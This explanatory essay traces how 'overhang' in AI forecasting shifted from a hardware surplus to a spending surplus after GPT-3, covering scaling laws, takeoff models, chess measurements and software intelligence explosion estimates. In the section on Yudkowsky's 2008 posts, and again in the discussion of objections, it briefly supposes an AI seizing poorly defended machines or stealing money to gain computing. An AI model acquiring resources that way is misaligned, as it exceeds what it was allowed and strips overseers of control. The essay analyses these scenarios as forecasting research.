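# How the meaning of "overhang" shifted from hardware to spending after GPT-3

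## What is an overhang, and what do you need to know to follow the argument?

In AI forecasting, an overhang is an unused surplus of one input that could quickly raise AI capability once a missing input arrives. The word has had two main meanings. In a hardware overhang, the world has enough cheap computing power for powerful AI and lacks only the software insight to use it. A spending overhang exists when researchers know the method and need only someone willing to pay for a much larger training run.

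The hardware meaning of "overhang" is older. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which enough computers already exist to run many powerful AI systems when someone finishes the software for one. The spending meaning dates from 2020, when writers mostly called it just "overhang".

The two versions differ on what sets off a jump, how large the jump is and how much warning comes before it. A hardware overhang ends when someone has an idea, which could happen in a small group that nobody is watching, and the size of the jump depends on how many existing machines the idea can use. A spending overhang ends when a company or a government decides to pay, and the size of the jump depends on how much money is available. This kind is likely to give more warning, because very large purchases are harder to hide than ideas.

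### GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, shifted the meaning of "overhang" towards spending. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), ten times more than any earlier model of its type. It had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was far bigger and used roughly a hundred times the training compute. The larger model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It scored 71.2% this way on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The best earlier system scored 68%, although it was tuned for such questions and could look things up. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from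 another.

In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) admitted to having expected the gains from making models bigger to be fading by the time of GPT-3. Gwern also noted that GPT-3, though expensive for machine learning, was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies. If making models bigger still worked and such organizations could afford it, the obvious question was why nobody had paid for it yet.

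### Training a model and running it

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to create a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic used each time the finished model runs. Training takes vastly more compute than a single run, as it did for GPT-3.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 billion operations. During training, the network first predicts the next token (the forward pass). The training program then compares the prediction with the actual token and works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust every parameter (the backward pass). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice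 as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token instead of two.

So a token costs only three times as much in training as in use. The real expense is repetition, because GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Dividing that by the 350 billion operations needed for a single token gives 900 billion, so the computation used to train GPT-3 would be enough to run it on 900 billion tokens of text. Brown and colleagues estimated that the trained model could generate 100 pages with about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

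This matters for overhangs because whoever trains a model already has the machines to run many copies of it. Suppose a cluster of machines took one month to train GPT-3 (an invented figure). Over the next month, the same cluster could in principle run about 35,000 copies, each handling ten tokens a second. The true number would be lower because machines are less efficient at generating text than at training, but Gwern also wrote of thousands of copies on the same hardware.

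The two versions of overhang often refer to different kinds of computing capacity. AI Impacts defines a hardware overhang by the computing available to *run* AI systems, so it expects many powerful systems to exist almost as soon as one does. The spending version is about the computing available to *train* a better system. A world could have plenty of computing to run AI systems and still be unable to afford the training run for a better one.

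### Spending, price-performance and software

Three things determine how much a training run can achieve with computing: the money its owner spends, the arithmetic that each dollar buys, and the use that the software makes of that arithmetic. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies them together:

**effective compute = spending × price-performance × software efficiency**

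In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, software efficiency rises when better algorithms, data or training techniques let a model reach the same capability with less computation. If a new technique halves the computation needed for a given result, software efficiency has doubled.

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar 1.49-fold. The product is about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the dashboard also reports. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure goes back to 2020. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in compute comes from spending. Software improvements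 are additional to this growth.

In this formula, Davidson assumes that some amount of computing, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that better software only lowers that amount. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet would reject this. On that view, software efficiency for the task is close to zero until someone has the idea, and no budget can make up for it. Much of the disagreement between the hardware and spending versions is about this assumption. Davidson's framework also leaves out data, which can run short even when there is enough money.

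With the formula in hand, an overhang can have a more exact definition, as a ratio:

**overhang = effective compute that someone could use soon ÷ effective compute in use now**

Zach Stein-Perlman suggested something similar for training in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), where an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A ratio of 1 means there is no overhang, while a ratio of 100 means developers could quickly make those runs 100 times larger.

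Of these factors, only software and spending can change quickly. Chips get cheaper over years, so over a few months price-performance is about the same on both sides of the division and cancels out. Despite the name, the jump in a hardware overhang comes from software, after hardware has built up slowly.

For example, suppose the best known program for some job needs 10³⁰ operations, while a large laboratory's budget buys 10²⁴, a million times too few. Then someone finds a method that needs only 10²¹. Software efficiency has risen a billionfold, and the same budget now covers the job a thousand times over. If the idea had come decades earlier, when the budget bought just 10²¹ operations, the laboratory could have done the job only once. The thousandfold surplus exists because chips became cheaper in the intervening years. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, where the software comes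 before the hardware is cheap and the first powerful AI is expensive and rare.

In a spending overhang, the software stays the same while the budget grows. Andy Jones had this case in mind in his July 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which compared GPT-3's estimated $5 million of training compute with technology budgets of around $100 billion a year. With prices and methods fixed, going from $5 million to $500 million gives a ratio of 100, all from the spending factor.

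The word "soon" in the definition greatly affects the size of an overhang. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they could take over the rest tomorrow, the ratio would be between 5 and 7. But other firms are using those chips for things like cloud services and recommending posts on social media. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% share and grow a third faster than the world total need about two and a half years to double that share, and about five years to reach 80%. Most of the headroom is therefore out of reach on a scale of months, which makes the overhang much smaller than the raw share suggests.

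### Scaling laws

The usual starting point for estimating what a model gains from more effective compute is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. Researchers call this error the loss, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next.

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues published the results of training a large number of language models of different sizes. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew:

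loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

This holds when the model is the right size for its compute budget and has enough data. The exponent is small, so the loss falls steadily, but large reductions take far more compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of roughly 3%. A hundredfold increase cuts it by about a fifth. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

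With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues found that the curve continued for two orders of magnitude beyond the range of the original experiments, with only small deviations. This made a bigger budget look like a fairly safe investment in 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later revised the exact fits in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that GPT-3 and its peers were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. There is also no proof that any such curve must continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ from one setting to another.

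Loss also doesn't directly measure anything a user would care about. A 20% lower loss could mean slightly better prose or a sudden ability to do arithmetic. Brown and colleagues saw fairly smooth improvement on many tasks as their models grew, though not on all. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the size they did. Since the scaling law made only the loss predictable, it seems wrong to infer from a smooth loss curve alone that capability will never jump.

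### Takeoff, and two meanings of "sudden"

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also discusses hardware overhang. Some writers define takeoff as starting earlier. Davidson, for example, measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate 100%, arguing that the more important disagreement is about the period before human-level AI.

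Two people could accept the same forecast and report quite different takeoff speeds if they measured different periods. Davidson's best guess for the climb from 20% to 100% was about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than four months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twenty years. For the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, Davidson guessed less than a year.

"Sudden" is also ambiguous. It can mean a large step between one system and the next, or a short time between the first clear warning and very large effects. People often switch between these meanings without saying so, but one can happen without the other.

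Scott Alexander, discussing Davidson's work on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the climb from 20% to 100% to the face of Mount Everest. No point on the slope is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep. Davidson's best guess is that the climb takes about 10,000 times more effective compute. If developers made that climb in three years and released a new system every three months, each system would have a little over twice the effective compute of the one before. No single system would be a great leap, but the economy would have only three years to adjust.

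A large step between successive systems can also come with plenty of notice. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If a company built one openly and then trained a model with a hundred times the computing used for its last, the step would be very large, but its rivals would have had about two years' notice.

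## What did "hardware overhang" mean before GPT-3?

Writers on hardware overhang between 2008 and 2018 mostly agreed that a lack of better software was delaying powerful AI while computers kept getting cheaper. They disagreed about what was in surplus and whether that surplus would produce one very fast AI or many.

### The argument without the word

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long exchange of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world. Two of the posts, which were collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), make the case for an overhang without using the term.

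Carl Shulman wrote one of the two as a guest. It concerns brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into a computer model detailed enough to think as the original does. Shulman imagined a project whose thousands of human engineers produce an emulation that can do engineering work for less than an engineer's wage. The project then has little reason to hire anyone else, because it can make as many copies of its best engineer as its hardware can run. If a government gave the project a large part of the country's server farms, Shulman expected many millions of copies to start work immediately.

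Shulman put the feedback into a small equation:

**knowledge gained per year = hardware × emulated researchers per unit of hardware**

The last term goes up as knowledge accumulates, because better designs need less hardware for each researcher. Shulman concluded that too little hardware would slow the improvement to a crawl, and that ten times more would set off an explosion. That seems a little strong, because in this equation ten times the hardware only makes the same things happen ten times as fast, in the same order. A project that was going to run out of improvements would just run out sooner. The speed still matters, because with a thousand times the hardware a project would get through ten years of research in less than four days, as long as none of the work had to wait for physical experiments.

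Hanson replied that a project with cheap emulations would make a profit, but that this would give it no special advantage in research, since rivals can invest too. Shulman answered that only one project would know how to make cheap emulations at first, so its money would buy far more research than anyone else's. Much of their disagreement was about how long the secret would last. Hanson expected information to leak and found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

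Shulman also asked where the hardware would come from. Besides turning to a government, the options included selling music, games and books made by the emulations, or quietly approaching billionaires and chief executives who had server farms. In each case, the money would come after the software was built. Hanson considered how the first emulation would be funded. Hanson thought nobody would put up a trillion dollars for a 1% chance at it, even if the gamble were worth it to society, but dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion. Hanson's question is fairly close to the one people asked after GPT-3, except that Hanson expected falling costs to start the race, rather than a change of mind about budgets.

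Five days after Shulman's post, Yudkowsky described a race to build the first emulation in a world where nanotechnology has already made computers enormously powerful. The winning team is only one day ahead, but its emulations run at ten thousand times human speed. They do more than a year of thinking in an hour and use it to make themselves faster. Yudkowsky didn't find this future realistic, and he noted that it wouldn't happen if emulations arrived while computers were still slow. The first ones might then run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. The danger depends on whether the hardware or the software comes first, a distinction AI Impacts also drew ten years later.

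### Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff"

Yudkowsky used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post. The term may be older, since he mentions "a subtler sort of hardware overhang" without defining it, as if readers already knew a plainer sort.

The surplus here is speed. A processor of the time could take two billion sequential steps a second, 20 million times the rate of a neuron, which fires perhaps a hundred times a second. A brain that has to react within a second therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, and it makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity was a way around the slowness, something like looking up stored answers, and that a well-designed program wouldn't need it. If so, a medium-sized cluster of computers might think much faster than a person, even with less total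 computing power than a brain.

People lacked the theory to design such a program. Yudkowsky wrote that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting AI right could cause a huge and sudden jolt. In this version, one mind that thinks far faster than people would be enough, without any copies.

The argument depends on a doubtful view of the brain. A commenter under the post replied that the brain makes real use of its parallelism, more like a graphics chip. The reply has held up well, since today's language models run on chips built for parallel arithmetic. Even so, these models write much faster than people do.

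The meaning of "overhang" was already broadening in 2008, when Yudkowsky also mentioned an even subtler kind that didn't involve hardware. People had gathered experimental data that they weren't using efficiently, and a better reasoner could presumably learn more from it.

The same post describes a separate idea, which Yudkowsky called a resource bonanza, that looks more like a spending overhang. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then gets far more computing power. It could do this by taking over poorly defended machines across the internet, or by finding a service in such demand that half of its computers earn enough to rent all of them. Yudkowsky called the legal option "renting a bigger cloud".

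The program stays the same and only the amount of hardware changes. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing might make an AI of middling design only ten times faster at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five. Each later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, and so be more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can start a chain reaction. The brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

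Here *Hard Takeoff* comes closest to the idea that more money alone could produce a jump, but its scenario still differs from the one that GPT-3 prompted. The AI can already improve itself before it gets the extra hardware, which it rents or steals on its own. Yudkowsky also thought that extra computing would do little for a poor program. He wouldn't have feared Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. GPT-3 was a surprise partly because such a simple design gained so much from extra computing.

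### From one fast mind to many copies

Later writers put more weight on copying. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a possible "glut of hardware". They thought most of the field saw software as the bottleneck for powerful AI, and they suspected that the software would need new insight. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so when someone wrote the software, there might be enough machines to run many copies at high speed, which would amplify the effect of any improvement.

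*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, argues that even if the first AI takes decades of research, its software can then be copied until AIs fill the available hardware. People can't multiply like this, since it takes twenty years or more to raise and train another engineer.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry that dates mostly from October 2012, lists that chapter as a reference but defines the term more broadly. (LessWrong is a forum where many of these writers posted.) An overhang exists, by this definition, when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. This can happen just because the old algorithms were bad, even if cheap hardware hasn't piled up for decades.

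The entry also discussed what a large project could do with its existing algorithms. A chess program can use a whole supercomputer by searching more moves ahead. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could run more operations over its databases in parallel. According to the entry, this would help, but brute force was probably not the best use of the machines, and the real need was for better algorithms.

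They also gave a reason to think that the surplus might already exist. In 2012, enough computing power to emulate a brain seemed at least a decade away. But the brain's methods did not evolve to be easy to run on a computer, so a well-designed AI might need much less hardware than an emulation.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) probably gives the clearest account of the older idea, under the name "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, a twenty-year wait for the software would leave about a thousandfold surplus (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which a project could use to run more minds or faster ones. They thought the AI population could quickly overtake the human one, and digital minds might run thousands or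 millions of times faster than people.

A surplus of computing for running AI gives a fairly sure gain in how much work gets done, but a much less certain gain in how hard a problem the AI can solve. This is because a thousand copies of an AI are not the same as one mind a thousand times larger, as Yudkowsky had stressed in *Hard Takeoff*. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one human does. A thousand scientists who read a field's papers and talk to each other also can't match a single scientist who has read every paper and can compare their contents directly.

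### Overhangs in Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

Later in 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom fitted overhangs into a general account of takeoff. The central relation is a fraction:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, including any effort by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Suppose researchers need a year to double a system's abilities. If, working just as hard, they need only a week for the next doubling because they only have to install more computers, recalcitrance has fallen about fiftyfold.

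A hardware overhang would make recalcitrance low just as the software reached human level, because the next gains would need only more machines. Bostrom also discussed a content overhang, where the surplus is everything people have written down. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on this chapter, gives the example of a smart AI that reads the whole internet quickly and becomes much better as a result. The AI could not have done this earlier because it could not understand what it read.

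Each of these surpluses can be used only once, so an overhang wouldn't keep recalcitrance low throughout a long rise in capability. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff probably depends more on the top of the fraction, the effort that goes into improving the AI. As the AI gets better, it does more of the work of improving itself, and past a point Bostrom called the crossover, it does most of that work. If an overhang remains at the crossover, effort rises while recalcitrance is low, and the AI improves faster for both reasons.

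Algorithms could also make recalcitrance drop suddenly. Someone might find the last key insight when everything else is ready, which is also how a hardware overhang ends. Or a system might have two ways of solving a problem and use whichever works better. If the weaker one is improving faster, nobody outside notices until it overtakes the other, and then the whole system improves at the faster rate.

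Bostrom even allowed that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. This resembles a spending overhang, but Bostrom's takeoff starts at roughly human level, so the purchase multiplies a mind that already works. The gamble people discussed after GPT-3 was paying to make a much weaker system bigger to find out whether it would become intelligent. A participant in the comments on *Superintelligence 6* also doubted that cheap and useful hardware would still be unused by the time AI reached human level.

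Brain emulation needs three technologies: scanners to record the brain, models of how its parts work, and hardware to run the result. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom pointed out that the order in which they arrive affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, the first emulations are slow and expensive, as in Yudkowsky's harmless case, and everyone can watch them speed up. If the models come last, many fast computers may already be available to run the emulations.

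Another chapter of the book discusses whether faster hardware progress is good. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, summarizes two effects that are hard to reconcile. More hardware probably means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion (a rapid run of self-improvement). But it also means people need less understanding to build machine intelligence, because they can rely on brute force, and so it arrives sooner. If developers can make up for weak software with more computing, they will use some of the surplus to get there early, and less will remain when machine intelligence arrives. A large hardware overhang therefore requires a problem that extra computing can't solve without the right idea.

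### AI Impacts and the common ground

By 2018 the idea was settled enough that AI Impacts had a reference page on it. AI Impacts still emphasized large numbers of AI systems, and made their existence conditional on someone repurposing existing hardware for AI. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because most of the computers in a hardware overhang are already in use. They run banks, shops and weather forecasts, and their owners would have to stop doing those things or accept a good price for the machines. Shulman worried about this in 2008, when listing ways a project might get hold of server farms, but many later versions of the argument assume that copies of an AI will spread.

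Apart from Yudkowsky's unused data and Bostrom's unread internet, the surplus in these texts is computing that could run an AI, usually as many copies, and the jump comes once somebody has the software. When arguing about overhangs, these writers gave little attention to the computing it might take to create that software.

A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* had a different view in 2008. They guessed that the essential code would be short and that most of the mind would be a vast set of numbers produced by a learning process. That description fits GPT-3 well, since it needed an enormous training run before there was anything to copy.

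## How sudden a jump does the hardware version predict?

The size of the jump depends mostly on how long cheap hardware is available before the software is written. Carl Shulman, who had raised the issue for brain emulations in 2008, developed the argument with Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, in a 2010 paper. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* starts from a prediction by several AI researchers and commentators that computers would exceed the human brain in raw processing power within a few decades. They also predicted that once that power was cheap, someone would probably write human-level software within another two decades. On this view, human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

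Critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean anyone knows how to program it. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the talk, partly supports them. ("Singularity" here means roughly the point at which AI begins to improve itself explosively.) Hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that AI depends on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

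Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each side of this dispute should expect when human-level AI arrives.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck. Researchers know roughly how to write the software and are waiting for a machine that can run it. They will try as soon as the largest computer they can afford is big enough, so the first AI takes up nearly all of something like a top supercomputer, leaving little room for a second copy. The AI can become faster or more numerous only as new hardware arrives, so at first the intelligence explosion goes no faster than Moore's law, the trend for chips to improve exponentially.

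If software is the bottleneck, the result is the familiar hardware overhang. The jump is sharp because, once someone writes the program, the project can immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version.

So an optimist about software should expect AI to arrive early and take off fairly gently, while a pessimist should expect it late and suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival. The late case is also more dangerous because few people would be preparing for success after years of disappointing results.

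But "late" has to mean late compared with the hardware. If human-level AI needs a million times more computing power than a brain, it could arrive softly in 2100, with hardware still the bottleneck. It could also arrive late and softly if chips stopped getting cheaper while the idea was still missing.

### An example with copies

Suppose a project can spend $100 million a year on computing, and at some date this is just enough to run one copy of a human-level AI. Price-performance then doubles every two years. The table shows how many copies the same budget could run if the software insight comes immediately, ten years later or twenty years later.

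| Wait for the insight | Doublings of price-performance | Copies on the first day | Yearly cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 | 1 | $100 million |
| 10 years | 5 | 32 | about $3.1 million |
| 20 years | 10 | 1,024 | about $98,000 |

With no wait, the AI costs far more than any engineer it could replace, and the project gets a second copy only after two years. After a twenty-year wait, a copy costs about as much as an engineer, and the project has a thousand of them on the first day. In all three cases, the number of copies then doubles every two years, unless the copies speed up the doubling. A hardware overhang by itself therefore produces one large jump, followed by growth at the old rate.

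The example assumes that the budget never changes, that the program needs the same amount of computing whenever someone finds it, and that no weaker version has already used up part of the surplus. The number of copies also depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At the 1.49-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI reports for recent AI chips, the project would have about 54 copies after ten years and 2,900 after twenty.

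More seriously, the example ignores training. Shulman and Sandberg's soft case works if running the first AI takes nearly everything a project can afford. But, as with GPT-3, a project that can only just afford the training run already has enough machines to run a large AI workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses perhaps 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours on a research task, about one working day for a person. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The jump could therefore be quite sharp even if AI arrives early, while hardware is still the limit.

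This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this assumption could be wrong. Recent reasoning models improve when they are allowed to think longer, which suggests that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. In that case, even 10 million copies would initially do the work of only a few thousand people, and the arrival of the first such AI would look more like the soft case.

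*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar limit. Developers can deploy an AI only if the available data centres, power and cooling can support the computing it needs, so the time from human-level AI to superintelligence depends on how much spare capacity there is at the start. In the scenario with the most spare capacity, infrastructure stays ahead of the software's needs. If there is too little, developers have to wait for more to be built, however capable the software is.

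A thousand copies also don't add up to one much smarter system, as Yudkowsky had stressed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that when two teams do the same research, the second result is almost worthless. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Copies of the same model also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

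Suppose each doubling of the workforce makes research only 1.41 times faster. Going from one researcher to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so research would be only 32 times faster. AI copies would have some advantages over that many humans, since they can share code and notes and don't need years of training. Even so, the number of copies is probably a poor measure of how far ahead a project would be.

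### What chess shows

Chess is one of the few areas where people have measured an overhang, because it has a standard scale of playing strength, the Elo rating. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon compare two machines that played at about Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Deep Junior, which drew a match with him in 2003, used about 0.015 trillion. In six years, better software had cut the computing needed by a factor of 100. If hardware speed doubled every two years, a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years.

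This comparison is rough. Two short matches don't prove that the machines were equally strong, and Deep Blue relied on 480 special chess chips, whose work is hard to convert into ordinary instructions.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, tests more carefully how well a modern chess program would play on old machines. The test used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and imitated slower processors by limiting how many positions it could examine in a game. Stockfish played 10,000 simulated games or matches against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs, which placed each version on the Elo scale. The post then used old benchmarks to match each version to a processor and an approximate year.

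Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 ran about 70 million, so with modern software an ordinary computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a follow-up by the same author, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop processor. The author put the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing.

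The results also show roughly how much extra computing helps a single system. Cutting Stockfish from about 100,000 million instructions per second to 68 million lowered its rating by about 550 points, or roughly 50 points per halving. A thousandfold surplus therefore adds about 500 points, enough for the program to score around 95% against a version of itself without the surplus. That is a large gain, but a single doubling raises the expected score from 50% to only about 57%.

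The method has some problems. The program never ran on a real 486, and it was given a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such machines. Older processors also examined fewer positions per instruction, which reduces the overhang by a factor of about two. The advantage of modern software shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. Leela Chess Zero, which is based on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. So a new method may not run well on the hardware that has accumulated, especially if it needs different chips.

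A commenter objected that progress since Deep Blue was mostly a collection of "small, chess specific tricks", and that the experiment only shows there *was* an overhang in 1997. Chess might have none left today, just as adding whole numbers never had one because the obvious method is already close to the best. Any such measurement has this limit, because nobody can know how much computing a better program would save until somebody writes it.

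The overhang in chess didn't lead to a sudden jump either. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Programmers improved their software over many years, and IBM made up for weaker software with a supercomputer. So chess is fairly good evidence that a large hardware surplus existed, but much weaker evidence that such a surplus ends all at once.

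### Would developers leave the surplus unused?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a December 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any promising AI would already be running on close to the best hardware its developers could get. Developers who kept it on weak machines for years and expanded it only when it was ready to become superhuman would forgo profits. Testing and tuning would also take time, because hardware would be scarce throughout.

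This objection is a good one if the overhang is supposed to come from a lab that has a nearly finished mind on a small computer. It is weaker against Shulman and Sandberg's case, in which the older programs gain little from extra hardware and buying more would be a waste. A project can use all its hardware and still use it inefficiently. IBM gave Deep Blue enormous computing power, but a few years later better software did the same job with a hundredth as much.

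Another objection in the critique is that extra processors may not help, since many algorithms are hard to split into parts that run at the same time. Separate copies of the AI avoid this difficulty because each can run on its own machine. But this gives the project more workers to coordinate without making any of them smarter.

In 2014, some of Bostrom's readers also doubted that much spare hardware or unread text would be left by the time AI reached human level. One reply is that weaker systems may be unable to use the surplus. For example, a program that can't read gains nothing from a bigger library. But this doesn't explain why the ability to use the surplus would arrive so abruptly. Another reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would make a big difference to a small group, but much less to a government project that already had huge resources.

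*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* also calls it implausible that one key insight would be enough, because human intelligence is so complicated and AI had progressed steadily for 60 years. In the comments, a reader quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew of no really good historical example of a last insight that suddenly made something important work. Weak versions usually come first. Christiano thought nuclear weapons were probably the best counterexample, but the physics there has a natural gap, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

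Improving software in small steps would make the jump much less sudden. If software became a thousand times more efficient through ten doublings, one a year, developers would use up the surplus computing power over a decade. A late, decisive insight is still possible, but there is little historical reason to expect one. Progress would stay gradual only if the improvements kept coming at about the same speed, which might not happen once AI systems are the ones finding them.

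### The software intelligence explosion

The current form of the argument, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, doesn't need a single great insight. In this scenario, AI becomes able to do all the work of AI research, and the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on. These AI systems improve the software, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which improve it again. The surplus is the computing power that existing software uses inefficiently, and the missing input is a huge supply of research labour.

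In Forethought's toy model, a single AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AIs. Software progress speeds up or dies out depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The first three need 2, 6 and 18 papers, and there are 1, 2 and 4 AIs to write them, so they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers and take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then accelerates, and in the model it becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would eventually stop it.

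The dividing line is a doubling in the number of papers, because that is how fast the workforce grows. Forethought expresses this with a quantity r, the number of times that software doubles when the total research done so far doubles:

**length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)**

Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and there are twice as many researchers to do it. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress slows if r is below 1.

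Progress that is slowing down could still feel sudden at first. If software efficiency takes a month to double the first time and r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times more efficient. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Chan and colleagues report estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These values favour acceleration, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The data come from years when computing was growing quickly, which may have made researchers look more productive than they would be with fixed hardware. Forethought lowers its best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for this reason. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

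Using averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. They start with a software doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. But the averages also imply that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, whereas in models of research they usually make less because some work is duplicated. If adding researchers had half as strong an effect, and ideas also got harder to find half as quickly, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but doesn't by itself determine how suddenly.

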